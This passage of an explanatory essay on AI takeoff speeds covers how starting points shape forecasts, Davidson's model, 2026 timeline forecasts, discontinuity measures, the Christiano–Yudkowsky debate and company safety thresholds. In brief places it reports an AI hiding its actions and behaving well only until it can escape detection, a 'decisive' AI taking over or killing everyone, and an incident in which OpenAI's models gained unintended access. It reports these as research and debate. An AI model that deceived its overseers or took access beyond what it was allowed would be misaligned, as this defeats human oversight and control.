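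The choice of starting point can even reverse the order of two forecasts. Carla uses Ana's starting point but expects the gain to double every four months. She forecasts a takeoff of 26 months, longer than Ben's, although she expects tenfold uplift 13 months sooner.

Ana could also have chosen an earlier starting point. Starting at a gain of 1% adds another 20 months, and starting at 0.1% adds 20 more, so with an exponential trend she could make the takeoff almost any length.

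A similar confusion came up when Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed takeoff speeds. Christiano had written that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner. Yudkowsky objected that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect large impacts later, counting from the present. Each is right if a different date is held fixed. If superintelligence arrives in 2040 either way, a ten-year takeoff begins in 2030 and a one-year takeoff in 2039, so the slow one changes the world sooner. If both takeoffs begin in 2030, the slow one reaches superintelligence nine years later.

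### From 20% of tasks to 100%

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk, forecasts the time between two milestones. The first is when AI could readily take over 20% of cognitive tasks, and the second is when it could readily take over all of them. Davidson weights tasks by their economic value in 2020. Cognitive tasks include anything people could do remotely and anything they do with their brains, so part of a plumber's job counts. "Readily" means that organisations would find the necessary changes profitable and could make them within a year if they prioritised them.

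Davidson chose 20% because a few isolated successes, such as self-driving cars, might be enough to reach 5%, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the world. He calls the choice "fairly arbitrary" and doesn't know of a very principled way to pick the start or end of takeoff. He estimates that AI that could do a fifth of workers' work could add about $10 trillion a year, since workers earn about half of the world's annual output of roughly $100 trillion. He put the AI of 2023 below 1%.

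To estimate the duration, Davidson divides a distance by a speed. He measures both in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for algorithm quality. The distance is the increase in effective compute needed to go from training an AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to training one that can do all of them. His best guess is a 10,000-fold increase, though he finds anything from 10-fold to 100-million-fold plausible. The speed is how fast the effective compute used in the largest training run grows. He expects it to grow about tenfold every two years without any help from AI. At that rate, a 10,000-fold increase takes four tenfold steps, so the takeoff would last about eight years.

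A more detailed simulation includes more bottlenecks, so it gives about 12 years without AI's help. With AI's help, it gives about 5 years. When Davidson drew the inputs at random from the ranges he considered plausible, the median fell to about 3 years. One reason is that if full automation turns out to be easy, it can't be very far from 20% automation. AI research may also be easier to automate than the rest of the economy, in which case AI would already be speeding up its own progress when the takeoff began.

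Davidson then adjusted these results by eye for things the simulation leaves out, such as sudden jumps and delays in putting AI to work. The table gives his own estimates, which he described as "massively in flux".

| Chance that the takeoff is over | Counting tasks in the whole economy | Counting only tasks in AI R&D |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Within about 4 months | Within 1 year |
| 20% | Within about 10 months | Within 2 years |
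| 50% | Within 3 years | Within 5 years |
| 80% | Within 10 years | Within 12 years |
| 90% | Within 20 years | Within 25 years |

The right-hand column covers research on both software and hardware. Davidson expects AI R&D to be easier to automate than the economy as a whole, so a takeoff measured by R&D tasks starts earlier and takes longer. By the time AI can do 20% of the tasks in the whole economy, it may already do most of the tasks in AI R&D, and progress is fast from the start. Counting only R&D tasks includes an earlier period when AI helped much less. The two extra years in the median come from a change of definition, because Davidson's beliefs about AI are the same in both columns.

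Davidson also expects AI to take less than a year to go from matching human professionals at practically all cognitive tasks to greatly surpassing them. This period is close to what Bostrom meant by a takeoff, and it begins where Davidson's own takeoff ends. So someone could accurately quote Davidson as expecting a takeoff of five years, three years or less than one.

### Why not take the start from one forecast and the duration from another?

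Combining one person's start date with another person's duration would be a mistake in Davidson's model, because the two depend on each other. If AGI is easy to build, the distance is shorter. Companies can also cross it faster, because one training run will still use only a small share of the world's AI chips when the takeoff begins, and they can quickly increase that share. Davidson pairs his three-year median duration with a median AGI date of 2043.

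AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) notes that computing power and algorithms both improved faster than Davidson expected, and that with newer data his model gives a median for that date in the late 2020s or early 2030s. By the model's logic, the takeoff should now be shorter too.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project after leaving OpenAI, isn't sure that early takeoffs are faster. His group's model also links early takeoffs with speed, but he suggested in December 2025 that a late takeoff might be extremely fast because so much computing power would have accumulated by then.

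### Forecasts from 2026

Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from many people, has two questions about AGI. In late July 2026, the forecast was August 2028 for the first "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. The second question sets harder tests, including robotics tasks such as assembling a model car from instructions.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It defined AGI as AI that does better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median forecast for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records).

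Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, and the panel's median estimate of that chance was 80%. Without this condition, the date with even odds would be later than 2050, because of the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century.

The AI Futures Project forecasts when an automated coder will arrive, and then when what it calls a top-expert-dominating AI will, meaning one at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both also moved their January medians for the top-expert-dominating AI about a year and a half earlier, Kokotajlo from December 2030 to roughly mid-2029 and Lifland from January 2035 to roughly mid-2033.

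| Forecast | Issued | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | About mid-2029 |
| Lifland | April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2030 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | General AI, including some robotics | October 2032 |
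| Lifland | April 2026 | AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | About mid-2033 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | June 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | June 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts show how a modest disagreement about the start can grow by the end. Their median dates for the automated coder are two years apart. Getting from there to expert-level AI takes about one year on Kokotajlo's medians and about three on Lifland's, which adds another two years of disagreement, so their dates for expert-level AI are four years apart. The durations are only approximate, since the time between two median dates isn't the same as the median time between the two milestones.

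A commenter under *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* is close to Lifland on both milestones but expects the automated coder slightly earlier and expert-level AI slightly later. Both differences lengthen the takeoff, so if each were six months, the takeoff would be a year longer than Lifland's.

In August the AI Futures Project reported that its forecasts had moved slightly earlier. It also clarified that the forecasts assume AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, without a government slowing it down, for instance. Some of its forecasters had already been assuming this, but the group hadn't made it clear. The assumption makes its dates hard to compare with forecasts that allow for deliberate delays, especially in a year when OpenAI paused some of its work for safety reasons.

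### Counting doublings to the automated coder

The August update introduced a simple method that works like the example of Ana and Ben. It takes three numbers: how much AI speeds up coding now, how long the gain (the speedup minus 1) takes to double, and how large the speedup will be when the automated coder arrives. Kokotajlo's median estimates are 2x, five months and 20x. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months. That puts the automated coder in about May 2028.

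The forecast depends most on the starting speedup. METR measured a coding speedup of only 1.04 to 1.2, though it thinks this is too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.2 would lengthen the wait from 21 months to 33. Starting from 4, the average that Anthropic staff reported in April, would shorten it to 13. The choice of threshold matters much less. The group's full model implies a speedup of 32 instead of 20 when the automated coder arrives, and using 32 adds less than four months.

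The group used to rely on METR's time horizons, where the threshold is far less certain. In December 2025 Kokotajlo wondered whether an AI would need to complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a person a month or tasks that take 100 years. Those lengths are about ten doublings apart, so at four months per doubling, the choice would move the date by almost three and a half years, even though the milestone being forecast is the same. In April he cut the length he thought necessary from three years to one, which brings the date forward by about six months, assuming simple exponential growth.

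The August update also used a third method, which extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. All three methods gave similar dates for the automated coder. Kokotajlo found this encouraging because he had guessed the inputs without working out the results. The agreement only modestly supports those dates, since the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and the group acknowledges it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views.

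### How long is the takeoff in AI 2027?

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a companion to *AI 2027* that covers its later stages, assumes that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. This is an AI that can do the best human coder's work in AI research, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. The forecast estimates how long the remaining steps would take if people did all the software research with no increase in computing power for training, and then how much AI would speed up that work. It expects algorithmic progress to be 5 times as fast with a superhuman coder, 25 times with a superhuman AI researcher and 250 times with a superintelligent AI researcher.

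The scenario reaches superintelligence in December 2027, so the length of its takeoff depends on where one starts.

| Start | Date in the scenario | Time to superintelligence | Time people alone would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| First AI agents | Mid-2025 | About two and a half years | No estimate |
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 9 months | About 118 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | 4 months | About 114 years |
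| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 1 month | About 95 years |

The last column adds up the median estimates for each step. Starting the takeoff at the superintelligent researcher instead of the superhuman coder leaves out eight of the nine months that follow the superhuman coder, but only about a fifth of the research. So the choice of starting point affects the takeoff's length in months far more than the amount of research it includes.

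These estimates are extremely uncertain. The 80% interval for how long the last step alone would take people working without AI runs from 2.4 years to a million years. Assuming a superhuman coder in March 2027, the median date for superintelligence was April 2028, four months later than in the scenario, and the 80% interval ran from June 2027 to beyond 2100. Choosing March or August as the starting point makes little difference compared with that range.

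By December 2025, the group's new model predicted a slower takeoff. After adjusting its results, Lifland estimated a 30% chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence within a year, and a 60% chance of doing so within three years. The automated coder is a somewhat weaker milestone than the superhuman coder, so starting from it would have lengthened the predicted takeoff a little even if nobody had changed their mind. In August the group also accounted for the time it takes to train a new model before better algorithms can have an effect, which lengthened the predicted takeoff again.

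The August update estimated that AI was progressing at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. At 75% of that pace, the coding milestone would arrive in mid-2027. If the same ratio held after that, the scenario's nine months from the coding milestone to superintelligence would become twelve.

### Is a gap due to definitions or beliefs?

Cotra argues in Planned Obsolescence that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition "can easily double or triple your median forecast". The Metaculus forecasts from late July 2026 fit this well, putting weakly general AI about 25 months away and the harder kind about 75. The effect is proportionally large because the forecasts are short. Adding four years triples a two-year forecast but lengthens a 40-year forecast by only a tenth.

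Cotra's guesses imply that a takeoff ending at supremacy in AI research would last around three years if it starts at adequacy, but less than one year if it starts at parity.

We can be fairly sure that a gap is due to definitions when one person gives different dates for different milestones at the same time. When two people give different dates for the same milestone, the gap probably comes from their beliefs. For example, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates for the automated coder are two years apart. In a reply to a reader's question, the AI Futures Project traced part of this gap to their different estimates of the doubling time of METR's time horizons, which were 4 months for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Using Lifland's figure in Kokotajlo's model moves the date from June to October 2028, which is only about a sixth of the gap.

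Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee have a much larger disagreement of this kind, which a clearer definition would not settle. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, they discuss AI that could survive and multiply without people. Cotra thinks such AI is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it may never exist.

Forecasts often differ in both the milestone they use and the beliefs behind them. In 2026 Greenblatt gave a chance of slightly below 30% that AI R&D would be fully automated by the end of 2028, up from around 15%, according to Redwood Research. Kokotajlo's even odds of an automated coder by mid-2028 sound far more aggressive, but automating research is harder than automating coding, so the two forecasts could come from quite similar beliefs. It is even harder to tell how much of the difference between Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute comes from their milestones.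 The institute's should be easier to reach because it doesn't require any robotics, but it does require AI to beat very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute also asked different people.

A forecast can depend more than it should on how the question is worded. The *AI Futures Model* post cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median forecast was 2047 for unaided machines outperforming people at every possible task, and 2116 for all human occupations becoming fully automatable. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second should follow fairly soon after the first. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents hadn't thought the question through.

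Forecasts can also appear to disagree because they report different statistics. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2026) explains that some newspapers reporting in January 2026 that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast compared his group's old most likely year with a new median. The two can be far apart because a future milestone can't arrive before the present but could arrive decades from now. In December 2025, for example, Lifland gave the automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. *AI 2027* had used the most likely year, but Kokotajlo's median for AGI was already 2028 when it came out. By January 2026 his median was December 2030, two or three years later. Some articles also attributed results to Kokotajlo that the group had calculated with Lifland's inputs.

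Even one person's forecasts may refer to different milestones over time. The group's chart of Kokotajlo's AGI medians falls from 2050 to 2030 during 2020. The 2050 figure is a rough inference from a question about human-level machine intelligence, while the 2030 figure was his median for the point of no return. The figure for late 2023 was for automating 99% of fully remote jobs. The group treats these milestones as similar enough to plot together. Kokotajlo probably did change his mind a great deal in 2020, but part of the fall could reflect the change of milestone.

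A gap between forecasts also may not change what anyone does. A reader of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) observed that Kokotajlo's median for expert-level AI was less than two and a half years away, and that his disagreement with Lifland had grown as a ratio. Lifland replied that ratios can mislead. If one of them expected the AI in one day and the other in ten days, the forecasts would differ tenfold but call for much the same actions. This applies to Cotra's point too, because doubling a very short forecast may not matter much in practice.

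### When AGI means less

A less demanding definition of AGI makes the takeoff start earlier and last longer. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, claimed that AGI had more or less arrived with Claude Opus 4.5, at least by OpenAI's definition. Cotra disagreed in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. If AGI had arrived by the end of 2025 and superintelligence arrives at the end of 2030, the takeoff lasts at least five years. With the same date for superintelligence, the takeoff lasts only 18 months under a stricter definition that requires AGI to match top experts at virtually everything, if AGI in that sense arrives in mid-2029.

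In another Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra writes that people who expect AGI within a year or two are disproportionately likely to have a milder version of it in mind, which exaggerates how long they expect the takeoff from AGI to radical superintelligence to last. Someone who hears only "AGI next year, superintelligence in ten years" might wrongly conclude that the speaker expects slow progress once AI can do everything people can.

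But she doesn't think definitions explain most of the disagreement. She suspects that many people who aren't very worried about AI combine a short forecast for AGI with a very long one for AI transforming the physical world. To find out, she suggests asking people to forecast from the same starting point. If, in 2028, AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, how many years of progress, at the old human pace, would those fields then make in each calendar year?

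People who expect a fast takeoff think AI would become vastly superhuman within months and then produce centuries' worth of technology in months, weeks or days. Those who expect what Cotra calls a slow takeoff think AI would first have to automate the physical work of making chips and power, but would still make the world unrecognisable within years. Sceptics expect AI to speed up research modestly, or think it might only keep research from slowing down. Cotra grants that people who expect a slower takeoff probably also expect automated science to arrive later. But she asks everyone to assume the same starting date and the same level of AI, so any difference in their answers comes from what they expect to happen next.

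## How does the choice make change look sudden or gradual?

Several proposed starting points are firsts, such as the first AI that helps to improve AI or the first that builds its own successor. A first has either happened or it hasn't, so it always appears on a chart as a sudden step, however slowly the ability behind it grew. A child grows a few centimetres a year, but there is still one day when she is first tall enough for the roller coaster. Dating a takeoff from a first will therefore always make its start look sudden, which isn't evidence that AI itself changed suddenly.

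### A hundred steps in a row

Suppose a research project has 100 steps, an AI has to get every one right, and its mistakes are independent. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it finishes the project about 0.6% of the time (0.95^100 ≈ 0.006). At 99% per step it finishes 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it finishes 90% of the time. The same improvement looks gradual in tests of single steps, where the success rate rises by about five percentage points, but sudden in tests of whole projects, where it rises from under 1% to 90%.

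In the table, the AI's mistakes halve every six months.

| Month | Mistakes per 1,000 steps | Chance of finishing all 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.003% |
| 6 | 50 | 0.6% |
| 12 | 25 | 8% |
| 18 | 12.5 | 28% |
| 24 | 6.3 | 53% |
| 30 | 3.1 | 73% |
| 36 | 1.6 | 86% |

If a takeoff starts when an AI can finish such a project more than half the time, it starts shortly before month 24. Nothing unusual happens to the AI at that time.

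The jump in finished projects is real, though. A company can't leave an AI to work alone if the AI succeeds only once in 100 tries, but it might if the AI succeeds 90 times. So an AI's usefulness can change quickly while its skill improves steadily.

How soon an AI becomes useful depends partly on how people use it. If a computer can easily check whether a 100-step project has succeeded, a company can let the AI try 200 times. Even if the AI has only a 95% chance of getting each step right, the chance of at least one success is about 70%. The check makes the AI useful much earlier, at a skill level where it would otherwise be worthless.

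The same math was behind a debate about language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) described tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, on which small models did no better than chance but models above a certain size did much better. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring produced most of these jumps. Many of the tests gave credit only for a completely correct answer, so each digit was like a step in the project above. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave GPT-3 models partial credit for nearly correct answers, the arithmetic scores rose smoothly with size. They also made image models appear to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them more harshly.

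Later work found that scoring was only part of the explanation. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared language models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On some tasks, performance rose above chance only once prediction error fell below a certain level, even with scoring that could register small gains. A jump in a test score can therefore come from the scoring or from the model, and telling which requires a second way of scoring.

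### How many years early?

Anyone who calls a change sudden has to say what people should have expected instead. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains how the research group does this for past technologies. For each new record, its researchers estimate the earlier trend, usually as a straight line or an exponential. They then calculate how many years that trend would have taken to produce the same gain, and subtract the years that actually passed.

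Suppose the last record, five years ago, was 600 units, and progress had been two units a year. If an invention now reaches 800, the 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at that rate. The gain took five years, so it came 95 years early. AI Impacts calls a jump of at least ten years "substantial" and one of at least a hundred years "large". A jump is "robust" if a researcher judges that it clearly departs from a well-established trend.

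AI Impacts' definition of a jump differs a little from what people usually mean by "sudden". If a measure stood still for a century and then made up all the lost ground overnight, AI Impacts wouldn't count a jump, because the measure would only be back on its trend, though people who lived through the change would probably call it sudden.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group expanded until 2020, applies the method to 38 trends. Twenty contained a jump of at least ten years, and 15 contained one of at least a hundred. The group found 88 jumps but judged only 20 robust. Ten events produced jumps that were both robust and large. The group had looked for technologies that seemed likely to have jumped, so these figures probably overstate how often technologies jump in general.

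The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, put the speed at which an army could send a weapon across the ocean 351 years ahead of its trend. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but their speed didn't affect this record until one of them could fly the whole way, so 16 years of gains entered the record at once. Progress in AI research could look sudden for the same reason. If people count only AIs that can run a whole project, all the earlier progress on parts of a project will seem to arrive on one day.

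The size of a jump also depends on what one measures and which trend one assumes.

| Technology | One way of sizing the jump | Another way |
|---|---|---|
| The *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship | About 400 years early if ship sizes were growing exponentially | 11 or 13 years early if they were growing hyperbolically |
| The Eiffel Tower | About 10,000 years early among the tallest structures ever built | 54 years early among the tallest structures standing at the time |
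| Nuclear weapons | About 7,000 years early in energy per unit of weight | No clear progress in cost-effectiveness |
| Land speed records | No jump of ten years from a single straight line | Jumps of 12 to 25 years from several separate lines |

How sudden a jump looks depends on the trend it is compared with. Suppose a measure of AI ability is 1, 2, 4 and 8 in four successive years, and then 64 in the fifth. If the trend is exponential, going from 8 to 64 should take three doublings, or three years. It took one, so the jump is two years early. If the trend is a straight line that continues the last yearly gain of 4, the gain of 56 should take 14 years, so the jump is 13 years early. AI Impacts' rule for straight lines uses the average yearly gain before the jump, which would make the jump 23 years early.

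By the group's ten-year standard, the same five numbers contain either a substantial jump or none. The exponential is the better choice here because it fits the first four numbers perfectly, and AI Impacts favours exponentials in doubtful cases anyway. Real data rarely fit a curve this well. World output roughly follows a single hyperbola over 10,000 years, so we can call its growth continuous. But *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* points out that we can also call it discontinuous, because on a scale of millennia the Industrial Revolution "exploded out of nowhere". The essay settles on "continuous, but fast".

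The choice of starting point also affects which trend a new model is compared with. Suppose a new model's time horizon is 16 times as long as the previous record, which is four doublings. That is about 26 months of progress on METR's trend since 2019, but only about 12 on its faster trend since 2024. Someone who thinks a takeoff started in 2024 will use the faster trend and find the new model much less surprising, because they have already counted the faster pace as part of the takeoff.

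A ten-year standard is also very demanding for something that improves as fast as AI. If time horizons double every four months, ten years of progress is 30 doublings, or a billionfold increase. An AI that went overnight from doing tasks that take a person an hour to doing tasks that take three months would be only about three years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts wouldn't count that as a substantial jump, although it would transform AI research.

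So it doesn't mean much that AI Impacts found no ten-year jumps in its two AI trends. One was the rating of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018. The other was image recognition, where AlexNet, which helped start the modern AI boom in 2012, could be compared with only two earlier years of competition results. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts writes that it has seen no convincing argument that a large jump is more likely in AI than in technology in general, where the rate is very low. It adds that many thinkers disagree and that it considers the question open.

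### No agreed scale

The choice between an exponential and a straight line is partly a choice of scale. If we replace each number in the example with the number of doublings needed to reach it, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 64 become 0, 1, 2, 3 and 6. The first four now lie on a straight line, and the jump is two years ahead of that line. People who disagreed about whether the jump was two or 13 years early would agree if they could settle which scale to use.

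Ord argues that researchers usually can't measure how much better one AI system is than another. They don't agree on what intelligence is. Even if they agreed on how to rank every AI system from worst to best, they would still have to decide how large the gaps between them are, and there is often no obvious way to do so.

Researchers usually measure chess programs, for example, by Elo rating, which has risen roughly in a straight line. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, which gives a player's odds of winning. On that measure, the programs have improved exponentially, and neither description is wrong. Ord adds that progress can show increasing returns on one scale and diminishing returns on another.

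The 100-step project has the same problem. If an AI's success rate per step improves from 95% to 99.9%, it gains only about five percentage points, but its error rate falls 50-fold, from one mistake every 20 steps to one every 1,000.

Ord imagines an AI whose average time between mistakes becomes infinite on some date. A chart of that time would show a mathematical singularity, while a chart of the percentage of correct answers would only show the AI reaching 100%. Physicists call a singularity a coordinate singularity if a different measure would remove it. Similarly, an infinite time horizon on METR's measure would mean only that the AI never failed at the kinds of task METR tests. It could still be bad at things METR doesn't test, such as learning from experience.

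If a measure becomes infinite on a certain date, its logarithm becomes infinite on the same date. But a measure can grow faster than exponentially while its logarithm does not, so people have to choose a scale before they can settle whether AI is "accelerating."

Changing a chart's vertical scale moves points only up or down, so it can change the shape of a curve but not the order of events or the time between them. Answers to questions about order therefore depend less on the choice of scale than answers to questions about shape, and the best-known dispute about sudden takeoffs is largely about order.

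### Will earlier systems matter?

The dispute is between Christiano and Yudkowsky. Both think that someone may eventually build a decisive AI, one powerful enough to take over the world, and they disagree about what the world will look like just before that. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that weaker AI will already have transformed it. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. It is easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so someone will probably build the worse version first.
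2. A slightly worse version of an incredibly powerful AI would still have enormous effects.
3. People will therefore pay to build it as soon as they can. If someone can raise a sum of money to build an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth raising half as much for one that could merely transform it.

He applies the same reasoning to AI research. Before there is an AI that is great at improving AI, there will be one that is mediocre at it, so AI progress will speed up before anyone has AGI.

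In his 2021 debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky agreed that people will always be able to point afterwards to some earlier system, but said it needn't have had much effect. He rejected the idea that a system with 95% of the technology should have at least 10% of the impact. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the "brain tech" of humans but have had nowhere near 10% of the impact. Similarly, he said, nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used 95% of its ideas and handled 10% as many transactions.

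He also gave reasons why a nearly decisive AI might seem harmless or useless. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing would have a reason to behave well, since its operators would otherwise catch it, but that reason would disappear once it could hide everything. Regulations would also keep weaker systems from having much effect on the economy. He said people could already design a vaccine in a day, and the delay came from getting permission to sell it. He expected the world economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone.

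Christiano answered that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for usefulness, and a trait can change very abruptly when nothing is optimizing it. Companies will be trying to make AI useful at every stage, so he expects its usefulness to rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky replied that humans are still proof that a fairly small change in design can produce a mind that is good at far more things. If such a change exists for AI, developers might find it before their weaker systems had transformed the economy.

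They also disagreed about AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players. Yudkowsky pointed out that it contained little new technology and yet broke the trend in how well computers played Go. Christiano thought the jump was equal to only a few years of progress, and that it happened because a large laboratory took over a problem that individual programmers had been working on. He doesn't expect a similar jump with AGI, because so many companies will already be spending as much as they can.

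### Giving both sides the same start

Part of this dispute disappears when both sides count from the same event. In the debate, Christiano imagined AI doubling the speed of all AI research, then doubling it again after six months, and again after another three. If each doubling kept taking half as long as the last, all the later doublings would happen within a year of the first. Nine months after the first doubling, research would be eight times as fast as it was without AI. Someone who started counting then would see all the remaining doublings happen within three months.

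Christiano's "slow" takeoff ends in a fast one, and he would probably call it fast if he dated its start later. AISafety.info notes that he considers an intelligence explosion "very likely". He is also unsure that takeoff will be slow, and gives a fast one about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. In *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, Garfinkel (2020) separates the claim that AGI will emerge suddenly from the claim that explosive change will follow, which people tend to conflate. Christiano could accept the second claim and still doubt the first.

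But Christiano and Yudkowsky would still disagree under any shared definition of takeoff. Suppose both count from the day when AI first doubles the speed of AI research. Christiano expects AI to be an enormous industry by then, perhaps with trillions of dollars in revenue, and to keep getting more useful for at least several months afterward. Yudkowsky doubts that such a day will come before the decisive system does. He expects "weird prototypes" that nobody has yet used to automate much research, and thinks an AI might go from mediocre to great at improving itself in a month, or even an hour.

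The disagreement depends partly on investment and on how people use AI. Christiano said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if AI companies raised their total research spending from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year, which would let one project get far ahead of the others. He also thinks a sudden takeoff is very likely if people refuse to use AI in AI research for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day change their minds. Tegmark's story has the same pattern, because the Omegas leave Prometheus idle for so long.

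METR's findings at Anthropic support Christiano on one point, because AI sped up research there while the company still needed its researchers. But Christiano was talking about the whole field moving twice as fast, and METR's estimate is lower when it includes other companies' models.

This evidence doesn't refute Yudkowsky either. When Christiano asked whether he would be surprised if AI became a big deal within ten years without any "crazy AGI", he said he would be only mildly surprised. His main claim is about the last step to a decisive system, which nobody has taken. Christiano complained that their views led to few different predictions in advance. They looked for a bet on Codex, an early OpenAI coding model. Christiano expected it to earn less than $10 million a year at first and then double its income every year, but Yudkowsky said he had no right to be very surprised by either stagnation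 or a huge leap. Events before the decisive system can do little to settle the argument if one side allows for almost any path to it.

### Is AGI a milestone?

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan doubt that AGI is worth watching for. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they contrast it with the atomic bomb. The scientists who built the bomb could be certain that it had worked, and it soon affected the war and world politics. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AGI to have no clear moment of arrival and no immediate effect.

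They think people won't recognise AGI, because none of the usual definitions works well. OpenAI once defined it as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Whether a system meets this definition depends on how businesses and laws adapt as well as on the AI, so nobody can test for it in a laboratory. Researchers can test whether a system meets a definition based on benchmark scores, but developers can raise the scores without making the system more useful. When OpenAI released o3, a 2025 model that could search the web and use other tools as it reasoned, some commentators called it AGI and others saw only a small improvement.

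"AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI's effects will be slow because companies have to develop products, train staff and reorganise their work before a new technology makes much difference. This took decades for electricity and computers. Even in the Industrial Revolution, growth averaged below 3% a year, and the growth was remarkable mainly for how long it lasted. The paper also distinguishes capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is what its surroundings let it do. People can make an AI more capable without giving it more power, so the paper argues that no level of capability makes losing control inevitable.

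The argument about slow adoption is weaker than it looks. Yudkowsky also expects regulations and reluctant companies to hold back AI's effect on the economy, but he thinks this makes the eventual change more sudden, because the decisive system would arrive in a world that earlier systems had hardly altered. Slow adoption guarantees gradual change only if the most capable AI also has to wait for people to adopt it.

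Whether it would have to wait depends on whether people can reliably limit an AI's power. Kapoor and Narayanan think they can, and expect businesses to have strong reasons to do so. The Hugging Face incident is modest evidence against relying on this. OpenAI's models gained access that nobody meant to give them, although the company could still shut them down.

AI research is also a special case, because a company can use a better model there without waiting for the rest of the economy. Kapoor and Narayanan expect other things to slow that research down, including the cost of computing, the need to collect real-world data, and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas. But they concede that they could be wrong, in which case recursive self-improvement might speed up AI research without limit and cause some sudden effects. They want early warning systems for recursive self-improvement,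 and they point out that AGI could arrive long before or long after it.

Their case against AGI as a starting point is therefore much stronger than any they make against looking for a start in the feedback itself. They are right that a company's announcement of AGI would give people little guidance about what to do, but this is mainly because the term is so vague. A gradual change can still have a useful threshold. For example, the risk of a crash rises smoothly with the amount a driver has drunk, but the law sets a limit because police and drivers need to know how much is too much.

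## Which starting points do companies and governments act on?

Some AI companies have set limits of this kind for themselves. A threshold in a safety policy is a starting point like the others, except that someone is supposed to act when AI reaches it. A company will take precautions too late if it sets the threshold too high, or before it needs them if it sets the threshold too low.

### What the companies test for

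Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for handling catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for AI R&D. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. The first is a model that could replace the company's entire research and engineering staff at a similar cost. The second is for Anthropic's AI to improve as much in one year as it would in two at its baseline rate.

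Automated research or engineering must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues. Anthropic can count a doubling that it observes or one that it expects.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar policies. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* quotes OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, in which the company warned of an AI that "improves itself, which makes the system more capable of more improvements". The table uses OpenAI's April 2025 version and Google DeepMind's September 2025 version.

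| Threshold | Test | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, replacement | AI could replace all research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost | The company's own staff |
| Anthropic, pace | Two years of progress in one | Progress without significant help from AI |
| OpenAI, "High" | AI helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Researchers in 2024 |
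| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman AI researcher, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time, for several months | Progress in 2024 |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has helped to make progress substantially faster | Historical rates |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | The company's own teams |

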